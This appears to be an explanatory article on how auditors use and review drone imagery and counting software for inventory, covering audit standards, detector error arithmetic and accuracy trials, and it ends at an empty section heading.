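# Human review of automated counting in audits: corrections, error rates and the standards for relying on the result

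## What auditors count and why the count is checked

An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements, which managers prepare and which investors and lenders rely on. When a company holds a lot of goods, such as coal, cattle or trucks, the auditor needs evidence that the goods are there. For decades that evidence came from people walking round with count sheets. Since about 2016 the large audit firms have been trying out software that counts objects in photographs, reads labels from a drone, or works out the volume of a stockpile from an aerial survey. A person then reviews the automated count (the number of items or the volume that software produces from images, scans or other sensor data) and may correct it. Whether the result is good enough depends on what the auditor needs the count for.

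### The opinion and the evidence beneath it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on the auditor's general responsibilities, *AS 1000* (2024), requires the auditor to end an audit by giving an opinion on whether the company's financial statements, taken as a whole, are fair in all material respects under the accounting rules that apply. Managers are responsible for the statements and the auditor for the opinion. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence to form an opinion has to say so in the report or leave the engagement.

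The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. To provide it, the auditor reduces audit risk to an appropriately low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the statements are materially wrong. The standard gives no percentage for "high" or "low". In practice, the auditor tests only part of what the company has recorded, and a count can contain some errors and still be usable.

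How many errors an auditor can accept depends on materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of someone who relies on the financial statements. The auditor first sets a materiality amount for the statements as a whole. When planning the test of each balance, the auditor then sets a smaller amount, the tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error they will accept in that balance. It has to be smaller because errors in several balances can add up.

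Two claims about inventory matter most for counting. Existence is the claim that the recorded assets are there. Completeness is the claim that the company has recorded all the assets that are there. Suppose a dealer's books show 1,200 trailers at £10,000 each, £12 million in all, and the auditor has set tolerable misstatement at £400,000, or 40 trailers. If 15 of the listed trailers are missing, the existence claim is false for those 15 and the books overstate inventory by £150,000. That is within what the auditor planned to accept, though most auditors would still ask for a correction. If 60 are missing, the error is £600,000 and the auditor cannot accept the balance as recorded. Trailers in the yard that nobody entered in the books are a completeness error, which makes the books understate inventory.

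A list can both include trailers that are missing and omit trailers that are in the yard. If there are 60 of each, a perfect count comes to 1,200 and matches the books, even though the list has 120 errors. If the missing trailers were new and the unlisted ones are old, the balance in pounds is also wrong.

### Why the records are not enough

An auditor could try to establish all this from invoices, delivery notes and ledgers. Until 1939, most American auditors relied on weaker evidence, accepting managers' written statements about inventory without watching anyone count it. The practice changed after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug wholesaler. Its president, a convicted fraudster living under a false name, had installed his brothers to produce paperwork for sales that never took place. About $20 million of the $87 million of assets on the balance sheet was fictitious, and roughly half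 of that was inventory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, ordered hearings in December 1938, and the SEC's *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940) summarises the 501-page report that followed. By October 1939 the accountancy profession had issued its first Statement on Auditing Procedure, which made attending the count a normal part of an audit.

The documents at McKesson & Robbins agreed with one another because the same people had written them. It is harder to fake what an auditor sees in a warehouse. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2510*, the US inventory standard, auditors still cannot rely on tests of the accounting records alone for inventory that the company holds itself, and must make or observe some physical counts.

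A count does not establish who owns the goods, what condition they are in or what they are worth. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British edition of the international standard on inventory. That edition, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009), states that inspecting inventory helps to establish that it exists, "though not necessarily its ownership". A yard can hold trailers that belong to a supplier or a customer and look like all the others. A rusted trailer also counts the same as a new one. To value the goods, someone has to multiply the quantity by a cost and write down whatever will not sell for that much. Coal must first be converted from volume to tonnes. A person at the count may notice rust, dust or another firm's name on the crates, but someone who receives only a total from a drone flight cannot, unless they also look at the pictures.

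### A traditional stock count

The company does the counting. Its managers write instructions, send out teams with numbered count sheets and arrange for recounts. They also try to stop goods moving between areas during the count, because a pallet that moves could be counted twice or missed. The auditor reads the instructions beforehand and looks for the weak points the FRC lists, including unused count sheets that nobody accounts for, goods held on consignment, and deliveries just before or after the cutoff. During the count, the auditor inspects the goods and checks whether the teams follow the instructions.

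The auditor then makes test counts in two directions. In the dealer's yard, the auditor might pick 25 trailers from the count sheets and find each one by its serial number, which tests existence. The auditor then picks another 25 while walking the yard and looks for them on the sheets, which tests completeness. aCOWtancy, a training site for accountancy students, teaches the two directions this way. Neither test can replace the other. For example, a sample from the sheets, however large, cannot include a trailer that nobody wrote down.

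When the auditor's count differs from the company's, both sides recount and look for the cause. Earl, in guidance on the website of the accounting network RSM, describes how company staff check invoices, production logs and dispatch notes, record the final agreed quantity and the reason for the discrepancy, and adjust the stock system only after the right people have approved the change. Typical causes are mixed cartons, unlabelled items, or a carton that holds 25 items instead of the expected 20. The auditor keeps a record of the test counts, and usually copies of the count sheets, and later checks that the final inventory listing matches them, in case someone has changed the listing since the count.

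How much an auditor relies on a single day's count depends on the company's records. Practice Note 25, the UK's former guidance on attending stocktakes, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, distinguishes companies that keep detailed running records and check them with regular test counts from companies that keep none and must count everything near the year end. Where there are running records, the auditor checks whether managers investigate and correct all material differences between the records and the counts. If the records prove unreliable, the auditor may ask for a full count. The FRC, the UK regulator, withdrew the note in December 2018. According to its *Withdrawal of Practice Notes 25 and 27* (2018), the material attached to the auditing standards already covered much of the guidance. If the count isn't held at the year end, the auditor must also test the deliveries and sales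 between the two dates.

Nobody can count a coal pile, so the company estimates its volume. At Aberthaw in South Wales, where the German energy company RWE ran a coal-fired power station, an outside surveyor climbed over the heap with a two-metre GPS pole, took readings of position and height, and used them to draw contours and estimate the volume. The survey covered more than 1,200 points and took about four hours, according to Burridge's *Ready for take off*, a 2019 article in the magazine of Hong Kong's accountancy institute. The auditor, PwC, watched and then assessed the surveyor's data. PwC concedes in *Drones in audit* (2022) that an auditor working this way gets no volume data of its own. Unlike a test count of 25 trailers, watching the survey therefore doesn't give the auditor a second measurement.

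### From count sheets to drones

Stockpiles, and yards and warehouses with more items than a team can count in a day, were therefore obvious starting points for drones. Deloitte told Burridge that it had been trialling drones in audits since 2016, on land, crops, vehicles and buildings. EY's project became public in June 2017, when XBRL International's *Autonomous Airborne Auditors?* (2017) reported a proof of concept that used drones and image software to compare the stock in a warehouse or car park with what the auditor expected to find. EY's own announcement, which survives in Reporter's *EY Scaling the Use of Drones in the Audit Process*, listed two uses, counting vehicles at car plants and reading barcodes and rack labels in warehouses outside working hours.

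A year later Hermann Sidhu, who led EY's digital audit work, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Using drones to enhance audits* (2018) that the proof of concept had succeeded and that EY would run pilots with clients before deciding whether to go further. He said an auditor would know that a drone had missed a label because the scan would disagree with the company's running records and raise a flag. The flag alone does not show whether the drone missed the box or the box is not there, and if the drone misses a box that is also missing from the records, there is no disagreement to flag. Sidhu also acknowledged that a barcode does not show what is inside the box, so someone still has to open a few.

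He said the drone was 21 times as fast as a person. By February 2019, Burridge was quoting him on efficiency gains of up to 300 times. He didn't explain the basis of either figure, and both are best read as a firm's enthusiasm for its own project. The results of the pilots are hard to trace. *Audit innovation*, an undated page on EY's website, lists drones for inventory observation among the things the firm is "assessing".

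In 2018, EY's Canadian practice hired a drone operator to take about 300 photographs of a truck company's yard for a live audit, and the auditors used them to count every truck there. In CPA Canada's *Eye in the sky*, Andrew Morgan, a senior manager at the firm, compares this with counting 25 trucks in person. He says the count gives good assurance that the trucks exist, but makes no claim about who owns them.

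The coal at Aberthaw got more attention. In January 2019 PwC announced a "global first for the network" (PwC, 2019), meaning its own network of firms, not the profession. A fixed-wing drone took more than 300 images of the heap, and software used matching points in the images to build a three-dimensional model and measure the heap's volume. PwC's *Using drones in a global first for our audit practice* puts the reserve at 400,000 tonnes and the time taken at half an hour, compared with up to four hours on foot. This was a trial, and RWE's formal year-end accounts still used the surveyor's figure. PwC's staff told Burridge that they were working out how to make the method official with the firm's quality teams.

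PwC did not add drone testing of inventory to its official Audit Guide until October 2021. PwC's *An update on drones in audit* (2024) describes a checklist for deciding whether a drone suits the job and a set method for stockpiles, both of which are included in staff training. The firm has since counted fences and cattle and used satellite images to measure planted woodland, and many of the audits concerned were in their fifth year of using drones. This is the clearest case of a large firm moving from trial to routine, though the account comes only from PwC and gives no number of audits. In 2022 PwC had called the practice "far from the norm" and expected it to take another five to ten years to become ordinary. KPMG Australia had flown drones over stacked pallets to scan their barcodes, but Scott Guse, an audit partner there, told Burridge that he did not expect the practice to become really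 widespread, partly because satellite images can be a cheaper way to count cattle in a paddock.

Some more recent announcements of AI in auditing concern the analysis of records rather than physical counts. The platform that PwC Australia (2025) began rolling out to clients in October 2025, at a stated cost of $1 billion, analyses complete sets of a company's data. The rules for physical counts may change, as the PCAOB has a project to consider revising its inventory standard in view of the technology that companies and auditors now use.

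### Who runs the tool

The same drone and the same software can play different parts in an audit, depending on whose count they produce.

Sometimes the auditor runs the tool. In the method PwC describes, the audit team captures the whole stockpile at the same time as the client measures it, by drone or in some other way, and then compares the two volumes. The automated count is the auditor's own evidence, a test count that covers everything. An error in it does not change the company's books, but it can lead the auditor to miss an existing error or suspect one that isn't there.

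In other cases, the company runs the tool and the auditor tests it. PwC reports that more companies now fly their own drones over coal, biomass and aggregates. Their automated count goes into the accounts, along with any errors that nobody catches. The auditor has to evaluate the procedure and test the result, roughly as in a traditional stock count, but much of the procedure now happens in software, so watching the staff reveals little.

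An outside vendor may also run the tool for the company or the auditor. QuestUAV, a British drone company, built and flew the aircraft at Aberthaw for the auditor, while the surveyor with the GPS pole worked for RWE. PwC now uses approved vendors to process the data as well as capture it. The count belongs to whichever side hired the vendor, but perhaps neither the company nor the auditor knows in detail how the vendor turned the images into a number.

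If the company and the auditor each survey the same coal heap by drone and process the images in the same way, both may misjudge the ground beneath the coal by the same amount, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. The effect of a correction depends on whose count is corrected. When the company's staff remove a false count, meaning a duplicate or something that is not the kind of item being counted, they change the quantity that goes into the books. An auditor who makes the same correction to the auditor's own count changes the evidence used to test the books.

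## How software turns images into a count, and where errors enter

The usual software for counting trucks or pallets in photographs is an object detector, a program that draws a box round each thing it recognises and reports the number of boxes. Its developers train it on photographs in which people have drawn the boxes by hand. Someone has to take the pictures and join them before the detector runs, and the software then has to discard most of the boxes it draws. Errors can enter at each of these steps. Stockpiles need other methods, as do items crowded too densely for boxes.

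### Taking and joining the pictures

The operator starts by choosing the height, the camera angle and the route. Flying lower puts more pixels on each item but requires more pictures to cover the same ground. *Optimizing Automotive Inventory Management* (Zhang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to count new cars outside factories and at ports. The researchers flew a small drone over car parks at 25 to 35 metres and found that the detector's confidence dropped when the height varied. If the route leaves out a row of trailers behind the workshop, those trailers will be missing from the count, and a reviewer can't tell this from the total alone.

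One photograph rarely covers a whole yard, so the drone flies back and forth in parallel lines and takes overlapping pictures. The overlap is typically 60% to 80%, according to *On the move* (Schultz, Ellison-Neary and colleagues, 2024). Software finds the same points in neighbouring pictures and stitches them into one large image. Without stitching, a trailer that appears in four pictures could be counted four times. *Systematic Literature Review of Vision-Based Approaches to Outdoor Livestock Monitoring* (2024) lists stitching as a common remedy for double counting.

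Stitching works as long as nothing moves. Schultz and colleagues simulated drone flights over a plot nearly 500 metres across, on which a single animal wandered. The simulation imitated stitching by ignoring repeat sightings if the animal had moved no more than four metres. Even so, the average count was 1.1 when neighbouring pictures only touched and 3.2 when they overlapped by 60%. The animal moved at 2 to 10 metres a second, so the result applies more to running animals and forklift trucks than to parked trailers. It is also a reason to keep the old practice of stopping traffic during a count.

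An animal that moves between two photographs can leave a "ghost", a blurred or half-transparent copy of itself, in the stitched image. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of large mammals* reports that in caribou surveys, both the detector and inexperienced human observers had trouble with ghosts, and some of the observers did worse than the detector. A reviewer who checks a count against the same stitched image may therefore accept a false count that can be caught only by looking at the original photographs.

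Some methods avoid stitching. The method in *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting* (2026) keeps the aerial photographs separate and finds the strip of ground in each that was already counted in the one before, so that the software can skip it. Helary, Lebreton and colleagues (2026), in *Drone-Based AI System for Automated Sheep Counting Using Detection and Tracking Models*, gave up mapping whole pastures and instead hovered a drone five to ten metres above a gate to count the sheep as they passed underneath.

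The operator also marks the area to count. If the boundary is too wide, the count includes the neighbour's trailers, and if it is too tight, the count misses a row. There needs to be a rule for trailers that straddle the line, or two people working on adjoining areas may both include them.

### From boxes to a total

The detector proposes boxes in the marked area, each with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A high score means that the contents of the box resemble the training examples. It should not be read as the probability that the box is right unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Zhang and colleagues used 0.8. Lowering the threshold keeps more half-hidden trailers, but also more sheds and skips that resemble them.

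Even above the threshold, one item usually has several boxes. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a face-detection example in which 60 boxes pass the threshold and two remain after the software merges the duplicates. In the standard method, called non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, so two equal boxes that each cover half of the other have an overlap of one third.

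Suppose the software has drawn two such boxes. With a limit of 0.3 it deletes one of them, and with a limit of 0.5 it keeps both. The 0.5 limit produces a false count if both boxes are on the same trailer, while the 0.3 limit misses an item if they are on two trailers parked close together. Any fixed limit trades false counts against missed items, as *A convnet for non-maximum suppression* (2015) points out. The choice is easy when items stand far apart, and *Learning non-maximum suppression* (2017) locates the difficulty in crowded scenes where items partly hide each other. Those are also the scenes that people least want to count by hand. Tilting the boxes helps, because upright boxes around cars parked at an angle overlap even when the cars don't touch. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a detector that turns each box to line up with its car.

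Some newer detectors do not need the overlap rule. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version of a widely used family of detectors that they develop, which they now train to give each item a single box. They say most detectors of this general type still depend on the rule. An item that appears in two images can still be counted twice, even if it gets only one box in each.

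### How errors add up and cancel

The automated count is the number of boxes left at the end. Let TP be the number of correct detections, FP the number of false counts and FN the number of missed items. Then:

- count = TP + FP
- true number = TP + FN
- net error = count − true number = FP − FN
- gross error = FP + FN

Precision is the share of counted things that are real items, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real items that the software counted, TP / (TP + FN). Recall divided by precision equals the count divided by the true number of items. The count is therefore exactly right whenever precision and recall are equal, whether both are 0.99 or both are 0.60.

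In this version of the trailer dealer example, the yard actually holds 1,200 trailers. The figures below are invented, but they change as real ones do when an operator raises the confidence threshold.

| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | Count | Net error | Gross error | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,190 | 70 | 10 | 1,260 | +60 | 80 | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 30 | 30 | 1,200 | 0 | 60 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
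| 0.8 | 1,110 | 5 | 90 | 1,115 | −85 | 95 | 0.996 | 0.925 |

The auditor can accept an error of 40 trailers, and only the middle setting, 0.5, stays within that. But its total is exactly right only because this yard has about as many trailer-like sheds as hidden trailers. In a yard with no sheds, the same setting would count 30 too few. An auditor who wants to match each box to a trailer on the company's list would also still have 60 errors to resolve.

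Helary and colleagues report over 99% correct counting of sheep at the gate in a few test videos. They trace the remaining errors to coloured sheep that the detector missed and dogs that it counted. These errors can offset each other, so if the detector missed two brown sheep and counted two dogs, the total would still be correct.

Research papers often give accuracy as average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report 98.8% for cars, but this does not mean their count was within 1.2% of the true total, because the system runs at only one threshold. They give no figure for the error in the total.

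### Crowds and stacks

When items are too small or too close together for boxes, software can estimate density instead. It is trained to give each pixel a small value so that the values across one item add up to about 1, and the count is the sum over all the pixels. An item half outside the picture adds about a half. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to work by Lempitsky and Zisserman in 2010, and rates such models as highly accurate but restricted to the categories they were built for, such as people or cars. The drawback for an audit is that a reviewer has no boxes to remove or add. If the software estimates 412.6 cattle, the reviewer can recount part of the image and compare totals, which gives the net error for that part but not the false counts and missed animals that produced it.

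Density estimation still only covers what the camera can see. For goods heaped in a box or container, Dumery, Etté and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection*, estimate the hidden items from the space they take up:

number of items = share of the space filled × volume of the stack ÷ volume of one item

One method for counting stacked items reconstructs the volume of the stack from photographs taken from several sides. A neural network then uses the depth of the gaps visible at the top to estimate how much of that volume is filled. The method assumes that the items are nearly identical and that the gaps are much the same all the way down.

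It made large errors on real goods, counting a box of 131 chocolates as 119 and a pile of 100 bricks as 73. Across 45 real scenes, its overcounts and undercounts, added together rather than offset, came to 36% of all the items. The 33 people who guessed from the same images in a contest had an average error of 79%, and those who spent longer did no better. A density-estimation program, which cannot account for hidden items, had an error of 93%. Scenes with thousands of items weigh heavily in all these percentages, but 36% is still far above the dealer's tolerable misstatement of about 3% of inventory. Dumery and colleagues used weight to establish the true number in their largest scenes, and an auditor who has a scale available would do better to use it.

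### Stockpiles

For a stockpile, as at Aberthaw, software builds a three-dimensional model of the heap from the photographs, then divides the ground into small squares. It multiplies the area of each square by the height of the surface above the base and adds the results to get the volume. Someone then multiplies the volume by the bulk density to get tonnes. Bulk density is the weight of a cubic metre of the material as it lies in the heap, including air gaps.

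The drone cannot photograph the ground under the coal, so the surveyor has to take the base from a survey made before the heap was there or assume that the ground runs smoothly from one edge to the other. A heap that covers 20,000 square metres and averages 10 metres high has a volume of 200,000 cubic metres and, at 0.85 tonnes per cubic metre, weighs 170,000 tonnes. If the assumed base is 20 centimetres too low, the measured volume includes 4,000 cubic metres of earth and is 2% too high. If the density figure is also 5% too high, the two errors multiply (1.02 × 1.05 = 1.071), and the tonnage is about 12,000 tonnes too high. For a heap averaging two metres high, the same 20 centimetres would be a 10% error in volume.

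Density is also hard to estimate, because coal gets heavier when wet and packs down under its own weight, so a sample from the surface may not represent the middle of the pile.

PwC attributes the greater accuracy of its drone surveys to the large number of points they collect, but it gives no error figures. More points improve the measurement of the top surface but not of the base or the density, which could now be the larger sources of error.

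### Asking a general model to count

Instead of training a detector, an auditor could upload a photograph to a vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images, and ask how many trailers are in the photograph. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models usually count a handful of objects correctly but often miscount when there are enough to fill a yard.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on exact counting. The models were right 59% to 92% of the time on photographs of 2 to 10 objects, but only 11% to 52% of the time on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. On the larger counts, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 24% and GPT-5 mini scored 12%. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025), which covers earlier models, errors rise steeply beyond about 30 objects and get worse when the objects or the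 background have busy patterns. Training may partly explain these errors. The image-reading parts of these models learn from captioned pictures, and *CountVideoBench* (2026) notes that captions contain almost no information about quantity.

An auditor could accept a count of 79 when the true number is 80, so *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) measured how often models came within 5% on very crowded images, as well as how often they were exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro was exact on 49% of these images and within 5% on 79%. None of the other six models compared came within 5% on more than 19%. The images showed symbols that a script had scattered on a blank background, without the clutter of a real yard, so even the 79% may overstate how well Gemini would count there.

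A low average error can hide occasional very large errors. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest average error of the models that answer with a number, 4.4 objects, but its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 23.7. The gap means that a small number of answers were far off, and an auditor who asks about one photograph cannot tell whether the answer is one of them.

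Researchers disagree about whether models count better if they locate each item first. A 2026 survey, *Object Counting Across Modalities*, concludes that general models often match or beat specialised counting software when the user tells them to do this. Jia and colleagues tested the idea by letting models place numbered tags on the image. In photographs with few objects, the tags helped four of the nine models, but only one clearly. With larger numbers of objects, the tags mostly made no difference or made the counts worse. The experiment is more specific than the survey and is the better guide to counting large numbers.

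A reviewer can check the tags a model places on an image. Per 100 objects, the most precise model missed 14.5 and made 13.9 false counts. The net error is under one object, but the gross error is 28. Some of that gross error comes from tags that landed just beside the right object, which can score as both a false count and a missed item. A model's reported total also doesn't always match its tags. Grok 4.5's total matched in only 37% of attempts.

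For an auditor testing existence, perhaps the most worrying result is that models can count objects that are not there. When Deng and colleagues asked about objects absent from the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at crowded scenes, correctly answered zero only 55% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that got none of the crowded scenes exactly right, did so 96% of the time.

### What makes a detector miscount

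Hidden items are the most obvious weakness of trained detectors. Kessler, Melching and colleagues (2021), in *Using Camera-Drones and Artificial Intelligence to Automate Warehouse Inventory*, filmed pallets at the outdoor warehouses of a German drinks distributor. The front view did not show how many stacks stood one behind another, so they suggested filming from above as well. In the car parks that Zhang and colleagues photographed, trees hid some of the cars. The people who labelled the training images marked a car only if at least 60% of it was visible, and left out cars under trees so that the detector would not learn to mistake trees for cars. This is sensible for training, but it makes the detector more likely to miss cars under trees. The detector did find some half-hidden cars, occasionally doing better than human observers, but it misclassified others.

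Shadows can make software miss vehicles or count ones that aren't there. A dark trailer on shaded tarmac loses contrast with its background, while a hard-edged shadow can look like a vehicle. Kessler and colleagues filmed on two sunny days and two cloudy ones to get a range of light. They also tried adding training images with artificially altered contrast, but this lowered accuracy in three of four versions of the test, so filming in different weather may be hard to replace. *Counting Cattle in UAV Images* names trees, white sheds and feeders as other possible sources of false counts, since software could mistake them for cattle.

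Mixed goods caused the drinks distributor's detector more trouble than the weather did. Its average precision was 27% when it had to tell pallets of beer from pallets of other drinks, and rose to 46% when it only had to find pallets. The simpler detector can count pallets, but somebody still has to identify the contents before valuing them, because beer and lemonade don't cost the same.

Detection errors are also more likely at the edges of images. Zhang and colleagues found that their detector sometimes mistook cars entering the frame for smaller objects. When Kessler and colleagues cut off the left and right quarters of every image, average precision rose from 46% to 70%. They could do this without losing pallets because the planned flight brings each row near the centre of some image. Without such a plan, cropping removes whatever was at the sides from the count.

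Detectors also make errors on images unlike their training data. The first public sheep pictures that Helary and colleagues used showed only white sheep. As the team added pictures with other colours and surroundings, recall rose from 0.83 to 0.97 over three versions of the detector. A change of equipment or place can reduce accuracy as much as a change of colour. In *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images*, the same detector was tested on two sets of pictures, taken by different drones with different cameras over different forests. Precision was 0.98 on both sets, but recall was 0.88 on the first and 0.71 on the second. Recall divided by precision gives the count as a share of the true total, so the counts would be about 10% too low on the first set and 28% too low on the second. Testing the tool only on the first set would not have revealed the larger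 undercount, and neither would checking the detector's boxes for false counts.

### What no detector can correct

A company's inventory can be wrong even if the detector has perfect precision and recall, because the detector only finds things that look like assets. For example, the formulas above count a sealed, empty carton as a correct detection. The method for stacked goods has a similar problem because it infers the inside of a stack from the gaps near the top, so a stack built around a hollow would be counted as full. An auditor who opens a few boxes to check should choose them without telling the company beforehand.

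A dealer who is 60 trailers short could borrow 60 for the day of the flight and return them the next morning. The trailers and the picture of them would be genuine, so only the ownership papers, or a second look after the count, would expose the shortfall.

A company with two yards can get its own trailers counted twice by moving them between counts. If the drone flies over the first yard on Monday and the second on Tuesday, trailers that travel overnight appear in both counts. Each count is correct for its day, but the combined total is too high. The auditor can photograph both yards at the same time or match serial numbers between them. Matching will usually require someone on the ground, because white trailers look much alike from the air.

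Images that the company supplies may also be old or altered. If the photograph was taken last year, the software may count the trailers correctly, but the count will be a year out of date. The date and location stored in the file are weak evidence, because whoever holds the file can change them. Someone could copy a row of trailers into an empty corner of the picture, and the detector would count them like any others. Convincing alterations no longer take much skill. Deng and colleagues used Google's image generator to make test pictures of subjects such as a lobster with one claw, and kept those that human checkers found visually plausible. Auditing standards set requirements for information that comes from the company, but the practical defence begins earlier, when the auditor chooses the time of the flight, attends it and takes the files straight from the drone.

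## How accurate automated counts have been in measured trials

The most direct test of automated counting as an audit procedure took place in 2018, at a sheep ranch and a cattle feedlot. In *Prepare for Takeoff*, Christ, Emett and colleagues (2019) compared a manual count with one that used drones and counting software. Counting time fell from 681 hours to 19, and the error rate from 0.15% to 0.03%. The paper appeared in the Review of Accounting Studies in 2021. EY, which had its own drone project, helped fund it. Later trials have mostly found larger errors, though many measured something other than the error in a total.

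### A feedlot and a sheep ranch in 2018

The researchers flew consumer drones, mostly more than 200 feet above the animals, and picked the best picture of each pen. They uploaded it to CountThings, a commercial counting app, and selected the area to count. The app then marked every animal it found there. They estimated the cost for a single audit at under $1,500, most of it for the drone. They chose cattle and sheep because the technology of the time worked best on items that look alike.

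At first they took several pictures of each pen, but with practice they found that one was enough. Wind drained the drone's battery. Accuracy depended partly on when they flew, because at certain times of day the animals cast shadows that the app would probably have counted as cattle.

The time saving is large but approximate. The comparison includes the cowboys' hours as well as the auditors', and at least one of the times was extrapolated from how long the audit team took to count a sample. The 681 hours for the manual count was probably extrapolated in this way. Even if the manual count would have taken only half that time, the drone method would still have been about 18 times as fast.

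The error rates are harder to interpret. They amount to 15 animals in 10,000 for the manual count and 3 in 10,000 for the drones. The paper's abstract does not state which count the researchers treated as correct, whether the percentages describe the whole herd or an average over pens, or whether anyone corrected the app's marks before the comparison.

The company's own records were an imperfect standard for checking the counts. Staff told the researchers that the overall total was rarely wrong, but the record for a single pen could be off by a few cows if the cowboys had been slow to enter a move. An error of three cows in a pen of 150 is 2%, far more than either error rate. The cowboys also sometimes asked for a recount when their number differed from the computer's, because a wrong count reflected badly on them. Recounting until the numbers match the records will make people seem more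 accurate than if they had counted once without seeing the records.

A person had probably corrected most of the 2018 app's mistakes before its error was measured at 0.03%. Detectors trained on feedlot cattle in 2024 still missed 7% to 12% of the animals, and without correction the app's false counts and missed items would have had to cancel out almost exactly. If a person did correct the counts, 0.03% is the error of the app and a careful reviewer together, and an audit firm using the app alone would probably not match it.

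For many audits, the improvement in accuracy would hardly matter. The trailer dealer's auditor can accept an error of 40 trailers in 1,200. An error of 0.15% is about two trailers, and 0.03% is less than half a trailer. The time saved matters more, because it could let the auditor count everything instead of a sample.

### Livestock trials since 2024

The closest recent comparison is a Brazilian master's dissertation, *Sistema de visão computacional para monitoramento de bovinos de corte em confinamento* (Pereira, 2025). It tested Cattle View, a system from the agricultural company Cargill, on drone pictures of pens at six commercial feedlots. The counts were 98.61% accurate on average, an error of about 1.4%, or two animals in a pen of 150. Because this is an average over pictures, the error in a feedlot's total could be smaller if overcounts in some pens offset undercounts in others.

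The average also excludes outliers. Pereira removed 189 of the 1,754 pictures, nearly 11%. Removing blurred or mislabelled pictures does no harm, but removing those with the largest count errors would make the system look more accurate than it is. If accuracy on the removed pictures had averaged 80%, the overall average would have been 96.6%, and the error 3.4% instead of 1.4%. An auditor can fly the drone again after a bad picture, but the inventory has to include every pen, so leaving out one in nine is not an option.

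The software also had to find the edge of each pen, and it got this wrong in 156 of the remaining 1,565 pictures. A reviewer who checks only whether each mark is on an animal could miss this error, because cattle wrongly counted from the next pen would pass that check.

Other researchers report how well the software detects individual animals, but not how this affects the total count. For *Automated Cattle Counting*, an undergraduate engineering dissertation, O'Brien (2024) trained five detectors on drone pictures of cattle at an Australian feedlot. The table shows the three that he trained on whole pictures. The last four columns are calculated for a hypothetical herd of 1,000, using his precision and recall.

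| Detector | Precision | Recall | Missed | False counts | Count | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, small | 96.0% | 88.4% | 116 | 37 | 921 | −79 |
| Roboflow | 96.0% | 91.0% | 90 | 38 | 948 | −52 |
| YOLOv8, medium | 95.9% | 93.2% | 68 | 40 | 972 | −28 |

All three detectors would count too few cattle. The medium detector's net error of 2.8% would be just inside the trailer dealer's limit, and the other two would be well outside it. The Roboflow detector would miss nearly twice as many cattle in its total as the medium one, although their average precision was almost the same, at 96.5% for the Roboflow detector and 96.7% for the medium one.

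O'Brien found no significant difference between pictures taken at 20, 30 and 40 metres, so an operator at a similar site could fly higher and take fewer pictures. When he trained both YOLOv8 detectors on pictures cut into small tiles, recall rose slightly for the small detector but fell from 93.2% to 90.5% for the medium one, probably because some animals were split between tiles.

A low detection score can be just as misleading as a high one. *UAV-Based Computer Vision for Cattle Detection and Feed Bunk Spatial Analysis* (Torrente, Giaretta and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for the same detector on the same pictures, 84.3% and 35.5%. The higher score accepts a box that overlaps the hand-drawn one by at least half, and the lower one averages over much stricter requirements. The lower score is mostly irrelevant to counting, because a loose box round a cow is as good as a tight one.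 The higher score doesn't measure the accuracy of a herd count either. The detector was built to study how cattle line up at a feed trough, so it marks heads and backs separately, and adding up all the boxes would count most of the animals twice.

In one trial, researchers trained the detector on flights from July and August 2024 and tested it on flights from October. The test was stricter than many in this respect. Mixing pictures from the same flights into both sets makes a test easier, because the detector has already seen nearly identical scenes. An auditor will also use the tool on a day that was not in its training data.

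Detection scores and count errors do not always improve to the same degree. On the aerial antelope pictures in *A unified three-branch deep learning framework for automated detection and counting*, a new method cut the count error for reedbuck by about 26%, on a measure that gives large errors extra weight, but average precision for the same species rose only a little. Someone choosing a method for an inventory count by detection score alone would have seen little reason to switch to the new one.

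A reported count error can be too low. *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (2026) compares counting methods for aerial wildlife surveys. The researchers set each method's threshold to give the smallest average error on the test pictures, which they acknowledge understates the errors. The comparison between methods is still fair because they treated all of them the same way, but an auditor has to choose the threshold before knowing the true number. One of the livestock sets also had only seven test pictures, too few to give a reliable error rate.

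The background also affects accuracy. KCUR (2025), a public radio station in Kansas City, reported on a University of Missouri system that finds ducks in drone pictures. The system correctly identified more than 95% of the ducks on open water, but only more than 80% of those in vegetation. A tool that does well on clean tarmac may do worse in a yard full of weeds and scrap.

Video can give better totals than single pictures. Helary and colleagues' sheep-counting system follows each animal from frame to frame, so the detector has several chances to find it. This may be why the system's totals at the gate were more accurate than expected from the detector's recall. However, the team tested the counting on only four videos and describes the system as a proof of concept.

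### Two photographs of parked vehicles

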